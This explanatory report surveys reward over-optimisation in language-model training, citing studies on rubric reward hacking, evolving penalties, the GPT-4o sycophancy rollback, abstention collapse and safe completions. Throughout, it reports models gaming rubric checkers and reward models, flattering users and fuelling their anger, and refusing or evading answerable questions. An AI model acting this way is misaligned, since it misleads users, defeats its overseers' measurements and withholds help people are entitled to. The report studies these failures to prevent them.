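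The gold judge may have favoured the immediate judges' policies, because it also answered immediately and came from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues asked a different model to compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the story from the immediate judges' policies in 42, which is close to chance. The gold judge also overlooked repetition. In one run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line at the point where it rated the policy highest.

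The evidence on whether larger policies over-optimise more is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' experiments with DPO, the smallest models over-optimised most. But when Raychev and colleagues used a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion one at about step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps.

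*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had earlier found sudden drops in true reward on simulated control tasks. It tested agents trained on nine deliberately flawed rewards. In five cases the agents earned low true reward, and in four of these the true reward dropped abruptly as the agents became more capable. In one task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway and was rewarded for high average speed, although the real goal was short journeys. Smaller networks merged the cars into traffic, which slowed other drivers slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. A smooth curve fitted to the smaller networks' results would not have predicted this drop in true reward.

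### Rubrics as a reward

Developers can also spell out what they want in a rubric, a checklist of criteria for each prompt. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that this lets an answer miss a critical criterion and make up the loss on easier ones. If a critical criterion has weight 5 and five minor ones have weight 1 each, an answer that meets only the minor ones still earns half the reward. One remedy is to group criteria and give credit only if an answer meets the whole group.

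In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated errors in checking a rubric from flaws in the rubric itself. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model to check answers against the rubric. Every 25 steps, three more capable models rechecked the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With the weak checker, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28% across both subjects, with no upward trend.

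The weak checker often gave answers credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for claims they never stated, or for text on the right topic that missed the specific point. The strong checker made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

Even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who rated the answers without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Criteria that reward a model for including something may encourage it to write longer answers with more claims, though Mahmoud and colleagues have only correlations to support this.

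They also found a way to decide when to stop training without consulting stronger judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers became once they removed the rubric. In every run, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three judges' score. The weak checker's own score could not be used to decide when to stop, because it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

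Other researchers try to make the rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so the list the policy optimises keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the rubric before training begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) study how exploitation starts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they plant known biases in the judge and look for the point where the true and measured rewards diverge.

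Ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models, are an older remedy. They help when only some of the models overrate an answer, but not when all of them do. Jacob Eisenstein and others concluded in a 2023 paper that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

### Penalties that change during training

A fixed rubric or reward model can't anticipate every way a policy will exploit it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore add new penalties as training goes on. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. For each task, a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the main reward. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

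1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs, with their scores and the current list of penalties. Labels show which outputs scored above the average for their prompt.
2. GLM 5.2 looks for bad habits in the high-scoring outputs, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones. It describes each habit precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single output.
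3. If GLM 5.2 found the habit in answers to at least two prompts and no current penalty covers it, a new penalty joins the list. Each round adds at most one.
4. A smaller and faster model checks every output against the whole list. Training subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each penalty that applies, so a reply with a score of 1.2 and two bad habits earns 0.2.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the outputs sampled at a step trigger it.

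GLM 5.2 writes the penalties in the background, so training doesn't have to wait.

Without penalties, some habits spread to most outputs. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of training, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the model's written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of reasoning that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

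GLM 5.2 wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counselling penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once, offering a menu of options and explaining brain science unprompted. The story penalties covered features such as sentimental epilogues and plots that escalate to a cosmic scale. More than 90% of the unpenalised counselling model's replies triggered at least one of the 20 counselling penalties. Its replies triggered over four on average, compared with fewer than two for the model trained with penalties.

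Baldo and colleagues measured quality with two outside benchmarks, both scored by language models. MindEval rates counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

| | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best point in training | 58.9 | 62.1 |
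| Stories, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The reward model's own scores were lower with penalties, at 0.92 instead of 1.00 for counselling and 10.93 instead of 12.19 for stories. A developer relying on those scores would have chosen the worse model in both tasks. The biggest gain in counselling was in the rating for natural, unformulaic replies, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66.

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, which could have biased the results. But two other models' ratings of the same counselling conversations showed gains at least as large. No human raters took part in these comparisons.

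The researchers also tried to fix the reward model itself. To its original set of roughly 30,000 pairs, they added about 15,000 more, each contrasting a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties with one that triggered at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When they trained a policy on it without penalties, quality again rose and then fell, and GLM 5.2 found mostly different habits from the earlier ones. Training on conversations of up to four replies, instead of single replies, didn't prevent the decline either. In both cases, evolving penalties worked better than using the reward model alone.

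This is good evidence that penalties can work when developers keep them up to date. It also suggests that updates matter, because even with Dynalize, replies that began with "Okay" became more common until a penalty that explicitly covered them took effect. But Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize with training that had no penalties, not with training on a fixed list of penalties, so they did not measure how much the updates contributed. The method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, and GLM 5.2, like any detector, can miss some of them.

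### The GPT-4o rollback

Over-optimisation can also affect models that the public uses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was an early assessment,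 and OpenAI reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's standard tests before release generally looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings and on which answers users prefer, so they could share the flaw in the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

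*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also found that ordinary performance scores sometimes stayed the same or improved while models learned to exploit loopholes.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a release if testers judge that the model has problems such as sycophancy or deception, even when user trials look good.

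## Punishing wrong answers: guessing and declining to answer

Wrong answers to factual questions are easier to penalise than flattery or a bad writing habit, because a program or a judge model can compare them with a known answer. A penalty may lead the model to give more right answers, but it may also lead it to abstain, which here means saying "I don't know" for lack of knowledge, not refusing a harmful request. Developers want some abstention, but how much they get depends on the scoring rule and on how training turns scores into updates.

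### When a guess pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Answering therefore beats abstaining only when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 3 it is 75%. The table shows the expected reward for answering each of three questions of different difficulty.

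| Chance of being right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A model that followed the rule perfectly would answer all three questions in the first case, two in the second and one in the third.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use λ = 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a main reason models still hallucinate, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. If two models know the same facts, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher than one that abstains. Developers use such scores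 to choose between models, training data and methods, so a change that reduces hallucination can seem to make a model worse.

The falsehoods begin earlier, in pretraining. A fact that appears only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday, follows no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer instead of making these errors, but not if it rewards guessing.

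The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment with four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models became less accurate. GPT-5's right answers fell from 49% to 42%, but its wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. The change therefore lowered GPT-5's score under ordinary grading, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point.

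Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that a model can guess in an exam and be more cautious elsewhere. The rule can either penalise wrong answers or give credit for abstaining. Taking off 3 points for a wrong answer sets the same 75% confidence threshold as giving 75% credit for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) When the prompts stated the rule, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. The researchers concede that real users rarely specify how confident they want a model to be.

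This experiment concerns how developers select models and involved no training. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about rewards. It used GRPO to train two open models on factual questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Both models stopped abstaining altogether, but wrong answers increased only in the model that had often declined to answer before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had declined 32.5% of the test questions, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had rarely declined, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it got more questions right.

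### Groups with no right answer

The obvious remedy is to set λ above zero. TruthRL, a method from 2025, does this with three reward levels: +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that maximised this reward would answer whenever it had a better than even chance of being right. But GRPO compares a few sampled outputs with each other instead of calculating that chance, and on a hard question there may be no right answer among them.

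The table shows the advantages that GRPO would give to groups of four outputs under TruthRL's reward.

| Outputs in the group | Each wrong answer | Each "I don't know" | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −0.58 | +1.73 | – |
| 2 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −1.00 | +1.00 | – |
| 1 wrong, 3 "I don't know" | −1.73 | +0.58 | – |
| 4 "I don't know" | – | 0 | – |
| 1 right, 2 wrong, 1 "I don't know" | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |

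In the first group the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. "I don't know" is the only output above the average, so training makes it more likely. The next groups will tend to contain more abstentions, and abstaining keeps a positive advantage until every output is "I don't know". All rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question. If it later became able to answer, its rewards would not change, because it would no longer produce an answer to score. Even in the last group, which includes a right answer, abstaining becomes somewhat more likely.

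Saying "I don't know" is the intended result when the model can't answer a question. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training that makes this response more likely on hard questions can also make it more likely on easy ones.

The size of the penalty doesn't change the update from the first three groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, just as it can cancel a penalty for cheating. Developers would therefore get the same update from these groups whether they wanted a cautious model or a bold one.

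### The abstention trap

Gao, Huang and colleagues call this failure the "abstention trap". They looked at groups of responses that their two models gave to factual questions. Among groups containing both abstentions and answers, the most common kind had only wrong answers. When they trained Llama with TruthRL's reward, accuracy fell sharply in the first steps at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning.

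Their own method, KARL, sets the reward according to whether a group contains at least one right answer. If it does, KARL treats the question as answerable and gives +1 to right answers and −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. If it doesn't, abstentions get +1 and wrong answers get −1. This reward alone would still favour abstention early in training, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first, half the questions use the simple reward of 1 or 0, under which a group of wrong answers and abstentions has no effect. In the second, all questions use the new reward.

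The table shows results on NaturalQuestions, the set of factual questions the researchers also drew their training data from. The last column shows right answers minus wrong answers, which is the score per 100 questions when λ = 1.

| Model and training | Right | Declined | Wrong | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, reward of 1 or 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
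| Llama, TruthRL's reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen, reward of 1 or 0 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
| Qwen, TruthRL's reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

TruthRL's reward didn't cause a complete collapse in these runs, and it cut wrong answers by more than KARL did. KARL scored higher for both models on a reliability measure from earlier work, which gives more weight to right answers when a model often abstains. With λ = 1, KARL is slightly better for Llama and slightly worse for Qwen. With λ = 3, TruthRL's reward is better for both. So KARL mainly recovers lost right answers, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

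Abstaining also spread to other kinds of task. After training with TruthRL's reward on factual questions alone, Llama declined 28.1% of the problems in a set of reasoning tasks, up from 2.1%, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it declined 11.3% and still got 62.5% right.

Training can also get stuck at the other extreme. When the first stage used the simple reward for every question, Llama stopped abstaining completely. The second stage rewarded abstention, but Llama never abstained, so there was nothing to reinforce.

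### A law of collapse

A KL divergence term might seem to protect against collapse, since it is there to keep the policy near its starting point. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* *and the KL Anchor*, prove that it may not. Let v be the model's score for answering a question instead of abstaining, so that it answers with probability p = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. The average update is then

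change in v ∝ p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first part of the bracket is the average gain from answering. The second is the KL term, which pulls the score towards its starting value v₀ with a strength set by β. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts. So both the reward and the KL term lose their effect as the model stops answering.

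A model with a separate v for every question would still end up close to the ideal threshold. Che and colleagues show that, in the class of models they analyse, collapse needs three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- All questions share the same few parameters for deciding whether to answer, and the signal of confidence that feeds into them is bounded.
- Abstaining is one of the outputs that the model can choose during training.

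For example, suppose that a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and that λ is 4.5. Answering an easy question gains 0.45 points on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4, so answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. The best policy is to answer only the easy half. In simulations where the model had a strong but imperfect signal of which questions were easy, it could have earned 0.199 points per question, but it stopped answering and earned nothing. With λ = 1, answering everything would gain points on average, and the model didn't stop answering.

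During the collapse, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer watching the reward would see it improve steadily while the model stopped answering.

GRPO speeds up the early part of this collapse and then changes the threshold for answering. Once a group of G outputs rarely contains more than one answer, a lone answer gets an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. This makes the threshold 50%, rather than the intended 82% in the example above. GRPO would then encourage answers that had a 50% to 82% chance of being right, which the large penalty was meant to discourage. Discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling new ones, a common way to avoid wasted steps, doesn't change the average reward update per sampled output.

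Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, using a method that subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They tracked 500 held-back questions of the kind that the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so training hadn't removed its ability to answer correctly. In a control, they removed only the reward updates from the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, so the penalties for wrong answers to hard questions had caused the model to decline easy ones.

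A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, though not on every question. Under the theory, such a recovery is possible but can come very late.

The researchers built the training mixtures to meet the first condition, and both models come from one family. Their setup also forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so they didn't test refusals that a model phrases freely. TruthRL's reported successes don't contradict the theory, because it uses λ = 1, where GRPO's change to the penalty has no effect, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than refusing.

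### "I don't know" on medical questions

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, January 2026) shows how narrow the useful range of rewards for declining to answer can be. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers plus "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, a wrong one earned −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward r, which the researchers varied. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

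| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen-3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

Granite never abstained when the reward for abstaining was −0.5 and always abstained when it was 0.3, which eliminated its right answers as well as its wrong ones. At −0.5, the threshold for answering equals the 25% success rate of a random guess among four options, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than guessing.

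These results fit the first of Che and colleagues' conditions. Before training, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer. That is above the thresholds at which it kept answering and below those at which it mostly or entirely stopped. Qwen started at 67.5%, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed.

Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% before training to 10.3% at the highest reward, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Part of the drop in wrong answers came just from offering "I don't know" as an option, since Qwen got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong with that option and no training. Training then removed 17 wrong answers per 100 questions and about as many right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the score barely changes (38.1 before training and 37.7 after). If a wrong answer loses three, the score rises from −16.5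 to 17.1. The larger penalty may well be realistic for medical questions, but a user who needs an answer would notice the loss of right ones.

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the change in Granite's behaviour is far too large to be noise.

They also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems, where it had abstained in only 0.03% of cases. With a reward of −0.25 for "I don't know", abstention fell to zero, because the model produced it too rarely for training to reinforce it. Training the model to imitate some "I don't know" answers first got it to abstain, but its accuracy fell. In one version with this imitation stage, raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention from 44.4% to 96.1% and reduced right answers from 21.3% to 1.9%.

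### Rewards that vary with difficulty

A fixed reward for declining applies equally to every question, and it can lead a model to decline nearly all of them. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models that use a search engine, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for declining. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right. A model trained with no reward for declining got 49.3% of questions right, but the model trained with the 0.05 reward declined 99.9% of questions and got none right. The researchers attribute this to "lazy refusal", since declining is easier than a search with several steps. The way GRPO scales rewards within a group would also contribute. In a group of three wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal's advantage is +1.73 however small its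 reward.

Their method, AWA-RL, first estimates the chance s that an ordinarily trained model answers each question correctly. The basic reward for declining is

1 − s^γ

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, declining earns about 0.37 on a question with a 10% chance of success and 0.13 on one with a 50% chance. Training lowers these rewards when the model declines more often than expected and raises them when it declines less often.

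The best results came from a model that had first imitated 5,000 searches by a stronger model. With AWA-RL it declined 19.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward of 0.2 did worse on both measures, at 64.9% and 48.8%. The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model and three sets of questions.

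In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimate difficulty from the fraction a of the group's attempted answers that are right, and add 1 − 2a to the advantage of each abstention. In the table's group with one right answer and two wrong ones, a is 1/3, so the advantage of "I don't know" rises from 0.30 to 0.63. They make the adjustment after GRPO has computed the advantages. When they changed the reward instead, the group's average changed too, which weakened the reinforcement of rare right answers and lowered accuracy by 0.76 percentage points.

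Training with TIAR led to better decisions about when to abstain than training with TruthRL on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and each result comes from a single training run. TIAR adds most to abstention when every attempt is wrong, which is the situation that Gao, Huang and colleagues blame for the trap. Pan, Zhao and colleagues trained for only 20 steps on 656 questions, so their results don't show whether training would stay stable for longer.

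### Training on confidence

Another remedy is to stop rewarding or penalising abstention during training. Che and colleagues make the model answer every question and report its confidence c, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term, known as the Brier score, is best on average when c equals the true chance of being right. After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Developers can then change λ without retraining, and the model can't earn a reward by going silent.

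The weight α has to be above 1. Without the first term, a model with accurate confidence receives an average reward of 1 − q(1 − q). That is 0.79 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.91 when it is right 10% of the time, so it could increase its reward by getting worse at hard questions and honestly reporting low confidence. With α = 2, the two rewards become 1.39 and 1.11, so the more accurate model receives the higher reward.

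In the trivia experiment, this training raised the share of questions the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. A simple classifier estimated the model's confidence from its internal activations. The experiment didn't test confidence that a model states in words, which may be less reliable.

An earlier method, RLCR, trains models to state a confidence score with each answer. He, He and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own method, RLEC, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In RLEC, the user states a target, such as 90% accuracy, and the model chooses whether to answer. In earlier attempts at this, models abstained equally often whatever the target. He and colleagues traced the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A higher target means a larger penalty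 for wrong answers, but most groups contained only one or two different rewards, so the division erased the difference in penalty size.

RLEC subtracts the group's average but skips the division. The penalty for a target t is t/(1 − t), which is 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%, so without the division, large penalties could dominate training. RLEC therefore scales down the rewards for high targets, a little at first and more as training goes on. This scaling doesn't change the threshold.

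As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions that a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target. Neither RLEC nor RLCR noticeably reduced a 30-billion-parameter model's ability to answer when it wasn't allowed to decline. But on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, accuracy with both methods averaged about 37 percentage points below the target, no better than with ordinary training. The methods helped more on mathematics, where the model could solve many of the problems, than on facts it had never learned.

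### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on questions it can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The other figures date from late October and appear in its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

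| Model | Rate of guessing |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

A model with a rate of 59% can be wrong on far fewer than 59% of all questions. If it knew 70% of the answers and guessed on 59% of the rest, it would be wrong on about 18% of all questions. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate has to be read alongside accuracy, as with Granite's perfect record on medical questions.

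The gap between 4% and 59% shows that leading models still differ widely in what they do when they don't know the answer, but the firm's figures don't show how any of these models were trained. A low rate could come from penalties for wrong answers, training on confidence, standing instructions to be cautious or something else. A model with a high rate may still have been penalised for guessing, since a penalty can lose its effect in training.

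## Curing one fault at the cost of another

Heavy penalties for wrong answers can produce a model that declines to answer, so one fault replaces another. Alexander described a longer cycle in Astral Codex Ten, in which penalising unhelpful answers leads to false ones, penalising false answers leads to offensive ones, and so on back to the start. This happens only if each penalty pushes the model into the next fault and the model has no reply that avoids them all.

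### One reward for several goals

Training needs a single number for each reply, so developers who want several things from a model have to combine them. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁ × helpfulness + w₂ × truth + w₃ × inoffensiveness

Suppose a beginner asks whether a short story is ready to publish, and it isn't. The model might praise the story and invent a list of magazines that would take it. It might say that the story is dull and the writer lazy. Or it might reply that taste varies and that it can't judge. The table scores each reply from 0 to 1 on each goal. Helpfulness here means how helpful the reply seems to the person rating it. The last two columns give the totals under two sets of weights, with the weights listed in the same order as the goals.

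| Reply | Helpful | True | Inoffensive | Total, weights 3, 1, 1 | Total, weights 3, 4, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False praise | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Blunt criticism | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Evasion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

False praise scores highest under the first set of weights. Raising the weight on truth from 1 to 4 makes blunt criticism the highest-scoring reply. If users then complain about rudeness and the developers raise the weight on inoffensiveness from 1 to 3, evasion scores highest, with 7.0 points. If users complain about evasion and the developers double the weight on helpfulness, false praise scores highest again, with 9.0 points against 8.8 for blunt criticism. The original fault returns even though each change strengthened a goal the developers really had.

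Suppose the model could also write a tactful reply that explains what works in the story, what doesn't and how to fix it, with scores of 0.8, 1 and 1. This reply would beat the other three under all four sets of weights. The circle therefore depends on which replies the model can write as well as on the weights. If the model rarely writes the tactful reply, training has few chances to reinforce it.

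If the rater can't tell that the praise is false and gives it full marks for truth, the praise outscores even the tactful reply under every set of weights. Reweighting can't fix this because the error is in the truth score.

### Evasive assistants

Anthropic's early assistants often gave evasive replies. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness comparisons, the researchers wanted to explore the model's weaknesses, so crowdworkers tried to provoke it and chose the more harmful of two replies at each step. The model therefore learned what not to do, but little about how to reply well to a harmful request.

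The model easily learned to refuse flatly, but it was hard to train it to respond better than that. In one early version, the policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. The researchers expected such a model to be very hard to provoke but not very helpful. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it.

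In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the earlier assistant's evasiveness to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded it. After one objectionable question, that assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Their new method used no human labels for harm. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies according to 16 written principles, and the new assistant learned to imitate the rewrites. An AI judge then compared pairs of replies using similar principles. The researchers trained the reward model on these comparisons and on human labels for helpfulness.

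The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and crowdworkers rated it less harmful than the earlier assistants at the same level of helpfulness. Some of that advantage may come from a change in the instructions, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This probably lowered the older assistant's score.

Training the new assistant for too long produced a different fault. The assistant could respond too harshly to harmful prompts, or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to them. Bai and colleagues reworded some principles to discourage accusatory replies. They also limited the AI judge's stated confidence to between 40% and 60% when it reasoned before choosing. Both changes seemed to help.

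### From refusals to safe completions

A model trained to refuse unacceptable requests can misjudge a request because of its wording. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. o3 fully answered a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance when it was phrased like a technical exercise, but refused when a request for the same information began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

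OpenAI's newer method, which it used in GPT-5, scores the reply instead of the request. One reward model rates how well the reply complies with OpenAI's safety rules (s), another rates how helpful it is (h), and both scores run from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

A dangerous answer with s = 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but earns little, because its h is low. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives, so a refusal that does this might have an h of 0.5 and earn 0.5. If the reward were a weighted sum, a bare refusal would earn all the points for safety.

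Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The version trained with the new method gave safer replies to requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe as the other version on the remaining requests. When requests were openly malicious, its safe replies scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that increase comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and a refusal with safety advice gets a higher one.

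The human ratings are better evidence, because the raters didn't see OpenAI's rules. For each of 2,000 prompts, three to five people compared the two models' replies without knowing which model had written which. The table shows how often they rated each model's replies safe, and how often they rated them more helpful than the other model's.

| Model and safety training | Safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
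| Test model, refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

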